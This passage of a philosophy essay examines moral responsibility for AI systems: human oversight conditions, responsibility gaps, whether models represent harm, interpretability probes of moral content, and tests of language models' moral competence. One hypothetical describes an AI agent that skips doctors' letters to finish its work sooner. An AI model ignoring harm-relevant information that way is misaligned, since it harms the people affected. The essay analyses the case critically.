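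Suppose they are right, and an automated car swerves to avoid a cyclist. The cyclist's safety is a reason for the driver, the designer and the lawmaker alike, so the fact that the car tracks it doesn't single out any of them. A car that tracked the driver's intentions would avoid this problem, because those intentions are hers whichever moral theory is correct.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but then a standard for engineers would depend on one side of an old dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, but they would lose the support of the theories about individual responsibility. He prefers the third option, which is to give up the claim that tracking helps to identify who is responsible. Tracking would then require only that the system respond to the right reasons, whoever has them, and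 tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend tracking by appealing to people's roles. In their example, the leader of a research group has an AI agent answer her correspondence and arrange her meetings. As a supervisor, she has a reason to make time for *her* students, and as a member of her university, she has a reason to keep its confidential work private. The duty of confidentiality may ultimately rest on reasons that anyone would have, but it enters this agent's instructions because of her roles. By tracking that duty, the agent therefore tracks her reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the account to cases where someone has such a role.

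Their reply seems right about the group leader, but in making it they concede much of Veluwenkamp's point. Her role identifies her as responsible, and one could establish that role without checking what the agent tracks. If the agent ignored her students altogether, she would still have to answer for it.

Kozlovski worries about the restriction to normative reasons. In Kozlovski's example, a gambling addict tells his automated car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has overwhelming normative reasons not to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Kozlovski discusses a proposal to set explicit moral limits on what a system considers, which could exclude a passenger's choice of destination. Veluwenkamp could also reply that people's right to decide where they go is itself a normative reason, so a car that takes the gambler to the casino may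 be tracking normative reasons.

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to determine a choice, even when the system has found all the relevant ones. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have good reasons for each, though neither career is better and the two aren't exactly equal. Suppose a hospital's software recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons leave the choice open. The doctor who follows the recommendation can't defend it by saying that the patient has young children, because other facts favoured the other patient. If designers gave every reason a numerical weight, the software would always produce an answer, but the weights might imply a precision that the values don't have.

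Tracking is still possible. Software that responds to reasons can exclude a patient who would gain nothing from the transplant. But when several acceptable options remain, tracking doesn't explain why the system picks one of them, and somebody still has to answer for the choice.

### The responsibility gap and harms that nobody foresaw

A responsibility gap exists when an autonomous system causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Kozlovski illustrates the danger with a case from Kevin Baum and others. Herbert makes his company's hiring decisions with the help of software that ranks applicants, and he rejects April because the software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to trust it. He doesn't know that he is discriminating, so he isn't to blame. He also can't explain the ranking, and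 his decision doesn't reveal any prejudice on his part.

The case shows that Herbert has an excuse, but there is a responsibility gap only if everyone else involved has one too. The software's makers may have neglected to test it for bias, or the accreditors may have been careless. Veluwenkamp also distinguishes cases in which nobody is responsible from cases in which somebody is but we can't find out who, perhaps because hundreds of people worked on the system. Better records would help only in the second kind of case. Some philosophers, including Tigard, deny that technology creates responsibility gaps.

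Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent gaps before any harm occurs. Their tracing condition is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to stop unwanted outcomes. A system that nobody is in a position to understand fails the condition, however well it behaves. The remedy might be to train its users, redesign it, or restrict it to operations that people understand.

This still leaves harms that nobody foresaw, but many of them were foreseeable in general terms, which is all the epistemic condition usually requires. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the group leader's AI agent turns down meetings for her, each time for a good reason. Students tend to ask at short notice, when others have already taken the slots, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them. She couldn't have predicted which student would go without supervision, but she could perhaps have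 foreseen that an agent judging each request separately might neglect some group of people, and checked for it.

Suppose she did check and gave the best instructions anyone could have, but the agent still exposed a confidential draft in a way that no earlier incident had suggested. Baum and colleagues say that she must answer for the harm whether or not she was at fault, which they call *strict moral answerability*. People whose interests her role required her to protect can demand an explanation from her. She might justify what happened, or admit that something went wrong but show that she wasn't to blame. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither, in which case she can still acknowledge the harm and apologise.

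Shoemaker's objection to this kind of view is that people are answerable only for what they had an opportunity to respond to, and they have no such opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from Kiener's earlier work. They agree that an opportunity is necessary, but say the person had it earlier, when she could have taken precautions.

Such opportunities are easy to find, since she could always have declined to use the agent. The requirement therefore excludes very little, and it is mainly her role that limits what she must answer for. Strict answerability also leaves part of the gap open, because someone may owe an explanation even though nobody deserves blame. That may be the right result. If a careful doctor prescribes a drug and it has a side effect that no trial could have revealed, she owes her patient an explanation but hasn't wronged him.

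### Whether a machine's mechanism can be its own

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system whose behaviour nobody understands and endorses to a manipulated or brainwashed person. The behaviour may respond to someone's reasons, but not to those of the people who are supposed to be in control. They are asking whether the mechanism belongs to people, but a similar comparison raises doubts about whether it could belong to a machine. Even if an AI agent responded to reasons as well as any editor, people would have chosen its training data, decided how to score its answers, and written its instructions. It might then be no more accountable than Beth, whose values brainwashers replaced overnight with another woman's.

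Beth's case differs from ordinary training because she already had values, which the brainwashers replaced. A model's weights typically start as random numbers, so its initial training doesn't override an earlier agent's commitments. A better parallel to Beth would be an AI agent that had worked for years and kept its promises until its owners retrained it overnight to serve a new client.

Alfred Mele has another case that removes this difference. A goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a particular action thirty years later. Ernie has no earlier values for her to erase, and he reasons as well as anyone. Some people think he can't be responsible, because he is carrying out Diana's plan. Others reply that a man with the same genes and the same life, but no designer, would deliberate in the same way, and that Diana's intentions don't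 reduce Ernie's control. If they are right, having a designer doesn't by itself prevent a machine from owning its mechanism.

Developers have far less power over a model than Diana has over Ernie, since they can't predict most of what it will do. But this difference may do little to show that the model has ownership. If Diana's design deprives Ernie of ownership, it is hard to see why he would have it just because she was worse at predicting what he would do.

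Parents, too, instil values in children who are too young to object. But children learn from experience that their choices affect people and that others hold them responsible. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition requires this sort of history, since an agent must have evidence that its choices matter and that it is a fair target of praise and blame.

A language model may well write that its choices affect people. If developers simply rewarded it for writing that, the belief, if the model has one, doesn't rest on evidence of those effects. An AI agent that reached the same conclusion from a record of its decisions and the complaints about them would come closer to meeting the condition that the belief rest on evidence. It would have more trouble coming to believe that it is a fair target of blame. Parents start to treat a child as responsible slightly before she is, which helps make her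 responsible. An AI agent whose users always blame the company has little evidence that anyone could properly blame the agent itself.

It also seems odd that ownership should depend on what agents believe about their own responsibility. Someone who became convinced that nobody is ever responsible for anything would apparently stop owning his mechanism, and so escape blame. Replying to critics, Fischer and Ravizza suggest, in what they call an incomplete sketch, that attitudes such as resentment respond to "self-engagement", a quality that concerns how the agent sees its own behaviour. This gives some reason to care about an agent's view of itself, but the difficulty is worse for machines, because a developer could ensure that an otherwise capable agent was never accountable by training it to regard itself as a mere tool.

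Accounts without a historical requirement avoid some of these problems. Harry Frankfurt held that people are responsible for acting on desires they identify with, however they came to have them. On a view like this, responsibility depends on how an agent is organised when it acts. This works well for copies because it treats them the same as their originals. Suppose an AI agent has spent years learning from complaints, and this morning its owners copied it onto a second server. Both agents would answer any complaint in the same way. On a historical account, we must either say the copy had experiences it never had or deny that it owns a mechanism identical to the original's.

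The drawback is that Frankfurt must also say that Beth is responsible for acting on her new values if she identifies with them. This makes it too easy for a machine to count as owning its values, because the training that instils a value can also instil approval of it. An agent's statement that it endorses its values is therefore weak evidence that they are its own. The evidence would be stronger if the agent could find fault with a value that its developers had rewarded, explain what was wrong with it, and act differently from then on.

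## Whether a system with no model of harm can respond to the fact that it causes harm

An agent can't find fault with its own action unless it can recognise what is wrong with that action. Under Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, an agent seems to count as responsive even if it can't recognise the one reason against its present action. Todd and Tognazzini argue that this is a flaw in the conditions. Their objection concerns human beings, but it also applies to machines that cause harm without representing it.

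### Blindness to a single reason

Todd and Tognazzini imagine a man, Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but as long as his mind works the way it does, nothing could lead him to see your pain as a reason. It seems unfair to blame him for slapping you, because he couldn't have recognised what was wrong with it. But he appears to be moderately responsive to reasons, since he recognises plenty of them, including moral ones, and sometimes refrains from slapping someone else because it would hurt them.

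Fischer and Ravizza could reply that someone with such an odd blind spot lacks the pattern of recognizing reasons that receptivity requires. But then Tony wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he can see that it would hurt her.

Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs to Fischer and Ravizza's account. The first is to claim that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all, which is hard to believe. The second limits this claim to reasons of the same type. That is more plausible, because it would be strange to see why one should keep a promise to Jim but not one to Jill. It doesn't solve the problem, though, because Tony could recognise every type of reason except those involving pain. Todd and Tognazzini therefore prefer the third, which also requires the agent to be receptive to the *actual* reason. This means there must be at least one possible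 situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present and the agent recognises it.

The recommendation system that only predicts clicks isn't to blame even without this addition, because it recognises no moral reasons at all. The addition would make a difference if engineers extended the system to keep violent videos from children and flashing lights from viewers with epilepsy. If we assume that the extended system recognises moral reasons for doing so, it could satisfy the original test for moderate responsiveness. But if nothing in it represents eating disorders, it can't recognise what is wrong with sending the dieting videos, so under the added requirement it isn't responsible for the harm they do.

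This verdict depends on how broadly we describe the reason. If the reason is that a video would damage a viewer's health, the system already recognises it when it protects people with epilepsy, but it doesn't recognise the narrower reason that a video would make an eating disorder worse. The deciding factor seems to be whether the system has a general idea of damage to health that it could apply to a new illness, or only a separate rule for flashing lights.

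### Four relations to harm

A system that causes harm might be in any of four positions:

- It doesn't represent the harm at all.
- It represents something that correlates with the harm, such as complaints.
- It represents the harm but doesn't use that information in choosing.
- It represents the harm and uses that information in choosing.

A numerical illustration, with invented figures, shows how these differ. The platform can send a group of subscribers either video A or video B.

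| | Probability of a click | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Video B | 0.28 | 0.001 |

For every thousand subscribers, A brings twenty more clicks than B and harms nineteen more people. A system that maximises clicks picks A. Even if A's harm probability rose to 1, the system would still pick A, because its calculation doesn't include harm.

Now suppose the system estimates the probability of harm and subtracts a penalty, with a weight *w* that engineers choose:

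score = P(click) − *w* × P(harm)

A scores 0.30 − 0.02*w* and B scores 0.28 − 0.001*w*. B wins if 0.019*w* is greater than 0.02, so *w* must be above about 1.05. That is a low threshold, since at that weight harming a person counts as only slightly worse than losing a click.

With a weight of exactly 1, the system still picks A, by 0.280 to 0.279, but it would switch to B if A's harm probability rose above 0.021. Harm can therefore affect its choice, even though it didn't change the outcome this time. With a weight of 0.01, the system would pick A even if A were certain to harm every viewer, and the same is true of any weight below about 0.02. The engineers could truthfully say that such a system takes harm into account, even though harm could make no difference to this choice.

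If the weight on harm is zero, the system might still estimate harm, perhaps for a monthly report to managers. But nobody could tell this from its recommendations, which would be the same without the estimate.

The route planner with its hundred-point deduction showed that a penalty doesn't by itself make a system receptive to a moral reason. But if neither harm nor signs of harm affect what a system does, the system can't be responding to harm.

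### When a proxy stops working

Suppose the system predicts complaints but has no estimate of harm, and half the people a video harms complain about it. The complaint probability is then 0.01 for A and 0.0005 for B. With a weight of 3 on complaints, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.2785, so the system correctly picks B.

Then the platform redesigns its app and moves the complaint form to a menu few people open, and complaints fall by 95%. A's complaint probability is now 0.0005 and B's is 0.000025, so A scores 0.2985 and B about 0.28. The system switches to A, although A harms as many people as before. Complaints can also rise without any harm. If an organised group sent thousands of complaints about a harmless baking video, the system would stop recommending it.

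The editor also relies on signs, such as a doctor's message, but she treats the message as evidence about the subscriber's condition. If the messages stopped because the mail server had failed, she wouldn't conclude that the subscriber had recovered, and she could look for other signs or ask. A system comes closer to representing harm the more it combines different signs and discounts any that the others contradict. The difference between representing harm and representing a correlate of it may therefore be gradual. Engineers can still test a given system by separating the sign from the harm and checking which one its choices follow.

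### Beckers's definition

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) offers a formal definition of responsibility meant to apply to current systems. The definition uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify how each one depends on others. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its action meets three conditions.

1. **Control.** The agent had control over the action. For an AI system, Beckers takes this to hold whenever the action results from the correct operation of its program.
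2. **Causation.** The action caused the outcome. Roughly, it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, or a chain of such steps connects the two. There must also be an alternative action that would not have caused the outcome by the same route.
3. **Knowledge.** Judging by the agent's own probabilities, some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Failing that, some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

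The third condition combines two earlier proposals. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees ask whether the agent could have reduced the probability of *causing* the outcome. In a definition based on the work of Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, the question is whether the agent could have reduced the probability of the outcome itself. Beckers also rejects the definitions of causation that both pairs use. Braham and van Hees's definition fails for indirect causes, such as a shot that kills through a bullet that might have missed.

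He uses a bombing to show how the proposals differ. Two assassins each have a switch connected to the same bomb, which has three detonators. The first detonator works if only the first assassin's switch is on, the second if only the second assassin's switch is on, and the third whenever the first assassin's switch is on. The bomb will explode if either or both switches are on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the first will turn his on. He turns on his own, the first assassin does nothing, and the bomb explodes.

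The second assassin had control over his switch, and he caused the explosion, since it would not have happened if he had left the switch off. By his own estimate, he also raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. He is therefore responsible on Beckers's definition, as he should be.

Under Braham and van Hees's condition, the second assassin is not responsible. If he turns his switch on, he causes the explosion only if the other switch is off, which has a probability of 0.4. If he leaves his switch off and the first assassin turns his on, which has a probability of 0.6, the detonator that needs only the first switch will work. The second assassin's inaction is part of what makes it work, so it counts as a cause of the explosion. Turning his switch on therefore reduces the probability that he will be a cause. Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome should take priority.

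The probability of being a cause still matters when an agent can't affect the outcome. Each member of a well-trained firing squad may be certain that the prisoner will die whatever he does. None raises the probability of the death, but each could have avoided causing it, and all are responsible under Beckers's definition. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. The second assassin's is 0.4, the amount by which he raised the probability of the explosion.

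Under Beckers's definition, the system that only predicts clicks isn't responsible for harm, which seems sensible. It assigns no probabilities to harm, so no alternative could be less harmful by its own estimate. The result is more doubtful for a system that estimates harm but doesn't use the estimate. If it picks A, and A causes a harm that it had estimated to be less likely with B, it meets the third condition. It also meets the first, because its program ran correctly. It is therefore responsible under the definition, although its estimate of harm could never have changed what it did.

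According to Dai, a system may represent complex moral judgements and still lack the control it would need to act on them. Accountability seems to require some connection between what the system represents and what it chooses, and reactivity adds that connection. Beckers might accept this, because he treats responsibility as weaker than blame and leaves harm and blame to later work.

Another difficulty is that Beckers introduces the knowledge condition as being about what an agent *should* have been able to foresee, but defines it using the probabilities the agent actually has. A company could therefore prevent its system from ever being responsible for harm by making sure the system never estimated the probability of harm, though this wouldn't excuse the company even if it might excuse the system.

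### Harm compared with what would have happened

The 0.02 figure for video A does not settle what counts as a harm. Suppose one subscriber in a thousand will relapse whatever she watches. Then video B, with a relapse rate of 0.001, harms nobody, and video A harms nineteen people in a thousand rather than twenty.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, build this comparison into a definition. An action harms someone to the extent that she is worse off than she would have been under a default action, such as doing nothing. If U measures how well things go for her, then in the simplest case

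harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the first term has to come from a causal model. If the model allows several possibilities, one averages over them, weighting each by how likely it is given what actually happened.

Responding to harm differs from counting bad outcomes, as an example from medicine shows. Suppose half of all patients with a disease survive without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Another drug cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so the survival rate is the same. But if the allergy is unrelated to the disease, half of the people the second drug kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without it. The first drug harms nobody. A system that compares only survival rates has no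 reason to prefer the first drug, but most doctors would prefer it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson prove that an algorithm whose objective doesn't compare the results of its actions with what would have happened otherwise will choose needlessly harmful actions after some changes in its environment. For example, training a medical system on more patient records doesn't remove the problem, because the records don't show what would have happened if the patients had been treated differently. So to respond to harm, and not just to bad results, a system needs a causal model of the people it affects.

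### Whether a capable agent must have such a model

Perhaps engineers don't need to build a model of harm themselves, because any sufficiently capable agent will acquire one. A 2025 result seems to support this. Richens and co-authors proved that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals, each requiring many steps, must have learned a model of how its environment responds to its actions.

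The proof recovers the model from the agent's behaviour. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a certain action is to have a certain result. She has the agent choose between two goals for many repetitions of the action: getting the result at most *k* times, or getting it more than *k* times. A competent agent picks whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. By changing *k* and noting where the agent switches, the observer can estimate the probability. The estimate is more accurate for agents that make fewer mistakes and can handle longer goals. The proof doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals.

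The recommendation system pursues one immediate goal, the next click, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has a world model. An AI agent that ran the whole platform for a year might come much closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. But the theorem is about predicting states of an environment the agent can fully observe. It gives no reason to expect the agent to have modelled subscribers' health if the agent can't observe their health and none of its goals depends on it.

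Even an agent that could predict relapses might not have a harm model. It could predict that a subscriber will stop eating without representing this as bad for her, just as it could predict that she will change her phone. If people who relapse click on more videos, the agent might use the prediction to get more clicks. A harm model has to represent the relapse as making somebody's life worse and make that information available when the agent chooses, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has a model that does either.

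### Moral content inside language models

Language models learn from a lot of writing about cruelty, fairness and betrayal, so they may represent harm even if nobody designed them to. Two studies from 2026 looked for moral content in their internal states. Both used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

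Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used linear probes to examine three small open models from the research institute Ai2. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate two kinds of sentence using these numbers, and so finds a direction along which the two kinds differ. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. Each of six kinds of moral concern had 40 pairs of sentences, with 32 used to train each probe and the other eight to test it.

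In the smallest model, the probes for all six kinds reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. But each test had only 16 sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%, and choosing the best layer makes the result look better than it is. The six directions were also more similar to each other than those for six non-moral features such as tense and topic. Their average cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral features. The common element could be morality or emotional charge, and Reblitz-Richardson ran no test to distinguish the two.

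A probe shows that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. A doctor might likewise be able to read a patient's age from an X-ray of his hand, though the hand doesn't use that information. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also changed the internal states of the largest model. Removing the direction for one kind of moral concern affected the model's text about that concern more than its text about others, and adding the direction pushed the text towards that concern. These checks didn't include random directions for comparison, so the effects could partly come from disturbing the model in any way. Reblitz-Richardson calls the checks preliminary and doesn't claim they show that the model uses the directions.

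Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models from four families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For each of five kinds of moral concern, they averaged a model's internal states over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. They tested whether the direction this gave could pick out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concern. In the seven models that had been through only the first stage of training, it did better than chance for every concern.

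The weakest of these results may be only slightly better than chance, however. Yu and colleagues report a minimum AUC above 0.55, which means that, given a post with the label and a comparison post, the direction ranks the labeled post higher more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also report the layer that separated the posts best. The stronger combinations separate the posts considerably better, and together the results make it likely that models acquire some moral distinctions just by learning to predict text. Later training strengthened these distinctions in some models and weakened them in others.

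Yu and colleagues' evidence about causes is stronger. They added each direction to a model's internal state while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers shifted as expected, roughly in proportion to the amount added. They also broke the directions down into narrower features. In one model, separate features for care responded to physical suffering and to emotional distress. In 17 of 20 combinations, adding the ten most relevant features moved the answers at least as much as adding the whole direction.

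So changing these states can change what a model says about its values, but that doesn't show that a model normally relies on them when it decides what to do. The questionnaire asked for ratings, whereas the platform's agent has to choose whether to send a video. A more direct test would remove the direction for harm while an agent was making that choice, and remove a random direction for comparison. If the agent sent the dieting videos only when the direction for harm was missing, that would be good evidence that it normally uses that direction.

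The content that both studies decoded also falls short of a harm model. The probes and directions pick out moral features of text that a model reads, but to respond to the fact that it causes harm, a model must represent what its own output will do to someone. A model could recognise cruelty in every story it read and still not represent how its next recommendation will affect the subscriber. These studies give some reason to think that language models have the concepts a harm model would need, but they don't show that the models apply those concepts to their own conduct.

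### How much foresight responsibility needs

People are often to blame for harm they never thought about. A babysitter who leaves a toddler alone in the bath is negligent even if drowning never crossed her mind, because a reasonable person in her position would have taken more care. The law usually holds adults to this standard even if they are worse than most people at foreseeing danger. Moral blame seems to depend more on what the particular agent was capable of. Otherwise the system that only predicts clicks would be blameworthy just because a reasonable editor would have foreseen the harm.

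*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a harder case. Adam is autistic, knows that he shouldn't hurt people, and usually acts accordingly. He politely asks a friend whether her brother is well, although he knows that the brother is in prison. She is deeply ashamed of this, and the question upsets her. A reasonable person would probably have foreseen her distress, but according to the paper, Adam isn't to blame, because he couldn't imagine himself in her situation and so couldn't see the reason against asking.

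The paper bases this on research into counterfactual thinking. Autistic people in these studies could reason well about an imaginary situation described to them, but had more trouble coming up with one unprompted. In one study, participants had to work out that a character in a story had a false belief. Among those who could answer explicit questions about what would have happened otherwise, 44% of the autistic participants passed, compared with 76% of the others. In a later study, autistic children did better when the story stated the false belief outright. These are group differences, and many of the autistic participants passed, so we can't infer from a diagnosis what Adam could have foreseen. The example has to stipulate that he couldn't have foreseen his friend's distress.

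If we accept that stipulation, Adam is excused because he couldn't have realized without help that his question might embarrass his friend. Had someone pointed this out, he would have understood and kept quiet. If he asked her again after she had explained, he would have no excuse. So responsibility seems to require that an agent be able either to think of the possible harm on its own or to use a warning it has received.

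An AI agent built on a language model may sometimes be in Adam's position. If asked for the most popular videos, it might send dieting videos without considering eating disorders, although it would explain the danger if someone raised it. Whether it has an excuse depends on whether it could have raised the question itself. Unlike Adam, the system that only predicts clicks could not respond even to a warning. If someone added the doctor's letter to its input, it would use the letter only to predict clicks.

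The same paper objects to Todd and Tognazzini's extra requirement. It argues that Adam's difficulties also call for a stricter standard of reactivity, and that adopting both changes would return Fischer and Ravizza to strong responsiveness, which they reject. But the two changes don't seem to add up to strong responsiveness, which allows no lapses at all. Todd and Tognazzini require only that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason, and an agent can react to reasons regularly without doing so every time. A shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and usually resists the temptation would meet both of the stricter conditions even on the day he gives in.

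### Culpable ignorance

Todd and Tognazzini's requirement may still excuse too much if we apply it only to the moment of action. Suppose the editor finds letters from doctors tedious and sets up a filter that deletes them unread. When she later picks the dieting videos, she has no way of knowing about the subscriber's illness. But her ignorance is her own fault, and we can blame her for what it led to, as we do with the drunk driver. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, and it requires an earlier choice by the same agent, made when she could have recognised the risk of staying ignorant.

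The system that only predicts clicks never had such a choice. Its developers decided, before it made any recommendations, that it would learn from clicks and receive no information about health. It therefore has an excuse for its ignorance that the editor lacks.

The developers can't use the same excuse. A reasonable developer would have asked what a system trained only on clicks might do to people who click on things that are bad for them. If the developers never asked, they were negligent. If they avoided measuring harm so that nobody could accuse them of knowing about it, they are in the same position as the editor with her filter, or a worse one, because they kept information about harm from themselves and out of the system.

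People don't choose their upbringing either, but most of them later have chances to discover what it left out. A man who learned as a child to ignore other people's pain will meet friends and strangers who object, and we blame him partly for ignoring them. The recommendation system's clicks contain no such objections, and retraining it on more clicks would only make it better at predicting them.

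Some AI agents have chances to learn that they cause harm. Suppose an agent that sends videos for a platform can open letters from doctors but skips them to finish its work sooner. If it could recognise that an unopened letter might contain a reason not to send a video, it is at least partly responsible for its ignorance. Its developers may share the blame, especially if they rewarded it only for speed.

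## Whether language models detect moral reasons or react to surface features

Suppose the platform's AI agent refuses to send dieting videos to a subscriber whose file mentions an eating disorder. It may have recognised her illness as a reason not to send them, or it may have refused because the words "eating disorder" usually appear with cautious language in its training text. The refusal looks the same either way, but the agent shows receptivity only in the first case.

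### Why a correct verdict proves little

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates reasoning without genuine understanding. The problem is serious for language models because they learn from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong. Asking a model to explain its verdict is of limited help, because the training text is full of explanations too.

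Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare moral questions with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths problems would be bad at maths, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. A model that agrees with most people about moral cases may likewise be good only at predicting what people say about them.

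Most research has nevertheless measured agreement. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 on the moral competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 28 checked whether verdicts stayed consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and 23 examined whether models could pick out the facts that matter. Sixty-six used fixed test cases, so newer models may have been trained on them.

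Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which are meant to expose an imitator, with confirmatory tests for positive signs of competence. Pairs of nearly identical cases can serve as both kinds of test.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two cases that differ in one feature. Changing that feature should be able to change the verdict if it is morally relevant, and should leave the verdict the same if it is not. Fischer and Ravizza's test varies reasons in much the same way.

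In an invented example, engineers write 100 cases, each consisting of a request for videos and a subscriber's file, and make two edited copies of every case. In one copy they change something relevant, for instance by replacing an eating disorder with a broken wrist. In the other they change something irrelevant, such as moving the subscriber from Leeds to York. The model's verdict changes in 70 of the 100 cases after the relevant edit and in 25 after the irrelevant one.

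On their own, the 70 changed verdicts show that something about the relevant edits affects the model's answers, but not that their *relevance* does. A model that reacted to any change of wording might also change 70 verdicts, but it would then change about 70 after the irrelevant edits too. Even a model that chose between yes and no by tossing a coin would change about 50 verdicts after either kind of edit.

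If 25 verdicts change after edits that leave the moral reasons the same, some of those changes may be due to chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently twice. Engineers can estimate how many by running the unedited cases again. If 10 verdicts change between identical runs, the irrelevant edits seem to account for about 15 of the 25.

The gap of 45 points is the evidence of receptivity, because chance and sensitivity to wording don't explain that part of the 70, provided that both kinds of edit disturb the text about equally. With only 100 cases, the gap is uncertain by roughly 12 points in either direction. A perfect judge need not reach 100 on the relevant edits, because other reasons may outweigh the one that changed. But when verdicts do change, they should change in the right direction. Replacing the eating disorder with a broken wrist should turn refusals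 into approvals, not the reverse.

Even a large gap can mislead if the relevant edits also change words with strong moral associations. A model that had only learned to refuse whenever "disorder" appeared would do well on the pairs above. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the research, describes a 2022 study in which models relied heavily on literal rules and word associations and little on a rule's purpose. Engineers can check whether a model is reacting to the word by describing the eating disorder without naming it ("she has eaten one apple since Sunday") and by naming it where it doesn't matter ("she wrote her thesis on eating disorders").

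Researchers can also change only a word that has no moral meaning of its own, such as "with", "without", "before" or "after". A nurse who gives an injection before the patient agrees acts very differently, in moral terms, from one who gives it after. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses such pairs to examine the internal states of 14 models, and finds that a signal that had passed earlier checks followed the pairs' subject matter more than any moral standard.

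### When nothing relevant has changed

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested irrelevant edits on a large scale. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decided who was at fault.

Small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. The models' verdicts also changed in 4% to 13% of cases when they judged the same post again, so the small edits may have had almost no effect. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts, which is harder to attribute to chance. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and found that the central conflict was intact in all of them. But a narrator's voice can reveal her attitude,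 so some of these changes may have been responses to a real difference.

How the researchers asked the question mattered even more. When they changed where the instructions appeared, or whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, it gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, even though the facts of the conflict stayed the same.

These results correspond to the 25 in the worked example, and the experiment has no full counterpart to the 70. The results therefore show that the models are often unstable, but not how large the gap is. Some edits the researchers meant only as persuasion could also count as relevant. In one, the narrator admitted, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", and the models tended to blame her more. A person might do the same with some justification, since a habit of overreacting is evidence about what happened this time.

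Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used material that was less plausibly relevant. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. For example, a model might read about a foul smell and then choose between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. They tested GPT-4.1 and small models (three or four billion parameters) from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

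Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to follow a moral rule. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, whose probability of choosing the right action in clear-cut cases fell by more than 30% on average. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered that probability too, so much of the fall came from putting any story before the question. The stories averaged 941 characters, while each case had only a sentence of context and two options, and a story that much longer than the question might confuse a small model whatever it was about.

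GPT-4.1 did better. The stories made no statistically significant difference when it judged other people's conduct, but they did reduce its rule-following when it had to choose an action itself in clear-cut cases. The 30% figure therefore describes one small model and would be a poor guide to the larger models that companies use in their products.

### People are also swayed

Shaw and colleagues took their idea from experiments on people. In one, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful, and in another, the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Some philosophers and psychologists, known as situationists, conclude that circumstances explain much of the behavior we attribute to character. Their critics dispute the experiments or argue that a character trait can be sensitive to circumstances.

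If the situationists are even partly right, a test that failed any model whose judgments ever changed after an irrelevant edit would fail people too. When a man walks past an injured stranger because a lawnmower is running nearby, we don't usually conclude that he can't recognise reasons. Moderate responsiveness requires an understandable pattern but allows lapses, so a model's lapses count against it only if they are frequent or strange enough to break that pattern.

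Shaw and colleagues gave their distractors only to models. To compare models with people, researchers would have to give both the same pairs and measure the gap for each. Finding that models have exactly our weaknesses wouldn't be reassuring either, since we would expect an imitator to copy them.

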